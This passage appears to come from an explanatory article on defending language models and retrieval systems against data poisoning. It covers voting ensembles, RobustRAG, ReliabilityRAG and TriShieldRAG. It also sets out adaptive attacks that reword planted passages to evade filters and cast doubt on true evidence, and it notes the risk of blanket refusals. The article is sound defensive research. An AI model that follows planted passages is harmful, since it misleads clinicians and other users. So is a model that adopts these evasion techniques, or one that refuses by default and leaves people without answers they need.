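planted documents. The brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if ties go to the leading answer and 1 if they go to the runner-up. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because it removes one document and adds another, possibly in a different part.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows the method. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attacker can plant them only by poisoning training data.

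### Could a vote withstand 250 documents?

The gibberish-backdoor experiment used 250 planted documents. To withstand that many, an answer must lead by more than 500 votes, or by exactly 500 if ties are decided in its favour. The system would therefore need about 500 models even if they all agreed, and about 1,400 if they split 68 to 32 per cent, as in the example.

That rules the method out for large-scale pretraining. Ten trillion tokens divided among 1,400 models is about seven billion each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with roughly 360 million parameters, which would write far worse than a commercial chatbot. Voting can't supply knowledge that most of the models never learned. A program must also be able to count the models' answers, which is easy for "yes" or "no" but not for a paragraph of advice.

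Levine and Feizi tested image classifiers rather than language models, and found a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures, accuracy fell from 70 per cent with 50 parts to 56 per cent with 250 and 45 per cent with 1,000. Adding models didn't even improve the guarantee. With 50 parts, the system was certain to classify half of the test pictures correctly despite nine planted images, but with 250 parts it could withstand only five.

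The method works better on easier tasks. In recognising handwritten digits, 3,000 models that were each right only half the time reached 93 per cent accuracy by voting, and the answers for half of the test images withstood 509 planted images.

Fine-tuning is a more promising use, because all the models can start from the same base model and need only learn the specialism from their own part. Levine and Feizi tried something similar for attackers who can change only the labels on pictures. Their models shared what they had learned from all the unlabelled pictures, and each then trained on its own part's labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89 per cent even with 1,000 parts, and for half of the test pictures the answer was guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 labels changed. The guarantee covered only changes to labels, and a similar guarantee for fine-tuning would not cover poison in the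 base model.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 fine-tuning examples and wants to withstand 50 planted ones, about the number that worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo. It could train 200 models on 25 examples each and would need a vote of at least 151 to 49 to trust an answer. Twenty-five examples might be enough to teach a model a simple task such as filling in a form, but not to teach it much cardiology. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, no defence can withstand more than a constant multiple of the number of planted examples that this kind of voting can, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

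### Answering from each document separately

Retrieval systems can use the same idea without training extra models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which retrieves ten passages and asks the model the question ten times, each time with a single passage. The model can reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.

For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote among the answers. For open questions, it extracts keywords from each answer, drops the rare ones, and asks the model to answer using only the remaining keywords. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so repeating a claim in a planted passage doesn't give the claim more weight. A second version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how much one passage can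 change the total.

If an attacker plants one of the ten passages, it cannot overturn the leading answer among the nine genuine passages when that answer is ahead by at least two votes. Xiang and colleagues used this reasoning, and a longer version for open questions, to calculate the share of test questions the system was certain to get right. The share was 69 to 71 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent for open questions with short answers. In the short-answer test, it dropped to zero when half of the passages were planted.

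These are worst-case figures, and RobustRAG did better against actual attacks. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 16 per cent of questions about recent news correctly when one passage came from a PoisonedRAG-style attack, and 72 per cent with RobustRAG's keyword version. The researchers calculated the guarantees from clean passages and known answers, so a hospital can use them to compare systems but can't calculate one for the answer a doctor is reading.

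Without an attack, the method lowered accuracy on short questions by at most seven percentage points, and sometimes not at all. The drop was larger for longer answers. Mistral's score for writing short biographies fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71, depending on the version. Answers also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to generate.

RobustRAG offers less protection on specialised questions, which few of the retrieved passages may answer. In the short-answer tests, a keyword survived if it appeared in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting "I don't know". It needed support from two passages when there were ten answers, but from only one when there were five or fewer. A single poisoned passage could therefore get a false claim about two rarely prescribed drugs through to the final step.

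The method also struggles when no single passage contains the answer. For example, one document might say that drug A blocks an enzyme, and another that the body needs this enzyme to clear drug B. Finding the interaction requires both passages, and Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

### Keeping the documents that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to reduce the loss of quality in longer answers. Their system also first answers from each document separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software looks for the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

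The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of them planted at the top or bottom of the ranking. The planted document contained instructions to the model, but the researchers report similar trends for false statements. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers to Google search questions, and the last three give a quality score out of 100 for biographies.

| System | Questions, no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
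|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG answered nearly as well as the undefended system when there was no attack. Its defence was usually weaker when the planted document ranked first, because the ranking then favoured the attacker.

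Its guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the second model rarely misses a contradiction. That model scored about 91 per cent on a standard test but 70 per cent on deliberately difficult examples. It may miss a planted document that only plays down an interaction, because the contradiction with the other documents may not be clear enough.

A variant for searches that return 50 documents samples small sets of them, choosing higher-ranked documents more often. It held up reasonably well when 20 of the 50 were planted, but the researchers had put those 20 at the bottom of the ranking. With their standard weights, the planted documents would make up less than 4 per cent of those sampled.

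### Attacks designed against the defences

A defence that stops existing attacks can fail against an attack designed to beat it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of protection. It screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. This cut the success rate of attacks using the original PoisonedRAG documents from 79 to 1 per cent.

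The researchers then attacked their own system by removing the copied question from the start of each planted document and adding a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested got past the first layer. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on Google search questions, compared with 56 per cent when the system had no protection.

The vote didn't help because all three models read the same retrieved passages. At one point the models agreed 96 per cent of the time while the attack succeeded on nearly every question. A hospital that asks three chatbots should not take their agreement as confirmation if all three read the same web page. RobustRAG avoids this problem by processing the passages separately.

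*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack aimed at defences that look for suspiciously similar documents. Each planted passage has a different style and gives a different reason for the false answer. One passage also casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. For the false drug claim, this passage might say that early reports of an interaction came from a few unusual patients and that a later review found none.

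Chen and colleagues tried the attack on eight defences, including RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. It matched or beat earlier attacks in most set-ups, and improved on them most against defences that group similar passages or look for conflicts. This doesn't disprove RobustRAG's guarantee, which only covers attackers who plant no more than a stated number of passages. The single-document attack by Lu and colleagues would stay within that number, but they didn't test it against such defences.

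### One author with a hundred websites

All of these guarantees rely on counting documents, so copies count as independent sources. If six of ten search results come from six sites run by one saboteur, the false claim wins by six votes to four. If each origin were counted only once, it would lose by four votes to one. Even if the software recognised only four of the six sites as related, those four would share one vote and the false claim would lose by four votes to three.

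The simplest way to find copies is to compare their wording. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a language model write six passages supporting a false answer to each of nearly 3,000 questions. They measured how similar two passages were by

overlap = (words that appear in both) ÷ (words that appear in either).

In a test on 500 of the questions, a filter that flagged overlaps of 0.6 or more caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups.

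Comparing the passages' meanings, using vectors like those in a search system, worked better. One setting caught 86 per cent of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. A looser setting caught 99 per cent of the groups but flagged 12 per cent of the genuine pairs. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so even at the stricter setting, more than half of all clean searches would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent. A false alarm does less harm if the software counts the flagged passages as one vote instead of deleting them.

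Rewording also makes the false claim more convincing. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. The model gave the planted answer 4 per cent of the time when the planted passages were near-identical and 23 per cent when they were reworded. In both cases it was right less than a fifth of the time, and it often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

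*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a similar problem among hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. A defence that ignored participants with near-identical contributions worked even when 60 per cent of participants were identical fakes, but it failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. The paper proposes checking participants' identities before they can join.

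The equivalent for web pages would be to group them by who runs them, using clues such as domain records, shared hosting and publication times. A saboteur can hide these clues, but that is harder than rewording an article. Software would also have to follow citations, because documents from different publishers can rely on the same evidence. For example, the *Cureus* article's claim about bixonimania went back to the same inventor as the blog posts. A drawback of grouping by evidence is that ten sound guidelines based on one good trial would count as a single source.

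### Giving better sources more weight

A system can also give more weight to sources that have been right before. In theory, if sources are independent and each answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, the best weight for a source is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A regulator that is right 95 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a website that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. It would take eight such websites to outvote the regulator. A new site with no record would start at *p* = 0.5 and have no weight, so a saboteur would gain nothing by launching a hundred of them.

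A saboteur could still earn a good record by publishing thousands of accurate pages first, as the planned German copy of Wikipedia would have done, or by imitating a trusted publisher. A good general record is also weak evidence for any one obscure claim. TriShieldRAG's second layer took a document's provenance into account, but it didn't make up for the first layer's failure.

Researchers disagree about whether search rank is a reliable guide. Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues use it because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting such manipulation. The second argument is convincing for popular subjects, where a saboteur has to outrank established sites, but weaker in a data void, where the planted page may rank first. Staff who run a small medical library can set the weights themselves instead of relying on search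 rank.

### When should the system decline to answer?

If planted passages outnumber useful genuine ones, no method of counting passages can reliably produce the right answer. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person couldn't answer correctly from such passages alone. A cautious system could therefore decline to answer unless the leading claim has, say, at least three more independent sources than its nearest rival. It would often have to decline questions about two rarely prescribed drugs.

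Models don't seem to answer well by themselves when some of their sources are poisoned. Lee and Kim showed five models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, an example of answering "Unknown". When an ordinary search then returned planted passages alongside genuine ones, all five declined to answer less often than before. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 33 to 22 per cent in one set-up. The planted text presumably gave the models an answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know.

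When six of the ten passages were planted, the models declined to answer 16 to 46 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly from clean passages, and gave the planted answer to 21 to 29 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would be safer with a fixed rule in the software than with an instruction to be careful.

A system that declines too often is of little use. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to limit how far planted passages can shift the meaning of what the model reads, warns that blanket refusals lower an attack's success rate without making the system better. Testers should therefore report how many questions a system answers as well as how often those answers are correct.

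Attackers can also exploit a rule that tells a system to decline when its sources conflict. A company could plant contradictory claims about a rival's drug so that a clinical assistant stops answering questions about it. The assistant would do less harm if it showed a pharmacist the conflicting documents and where each came from, instead of only refusing.
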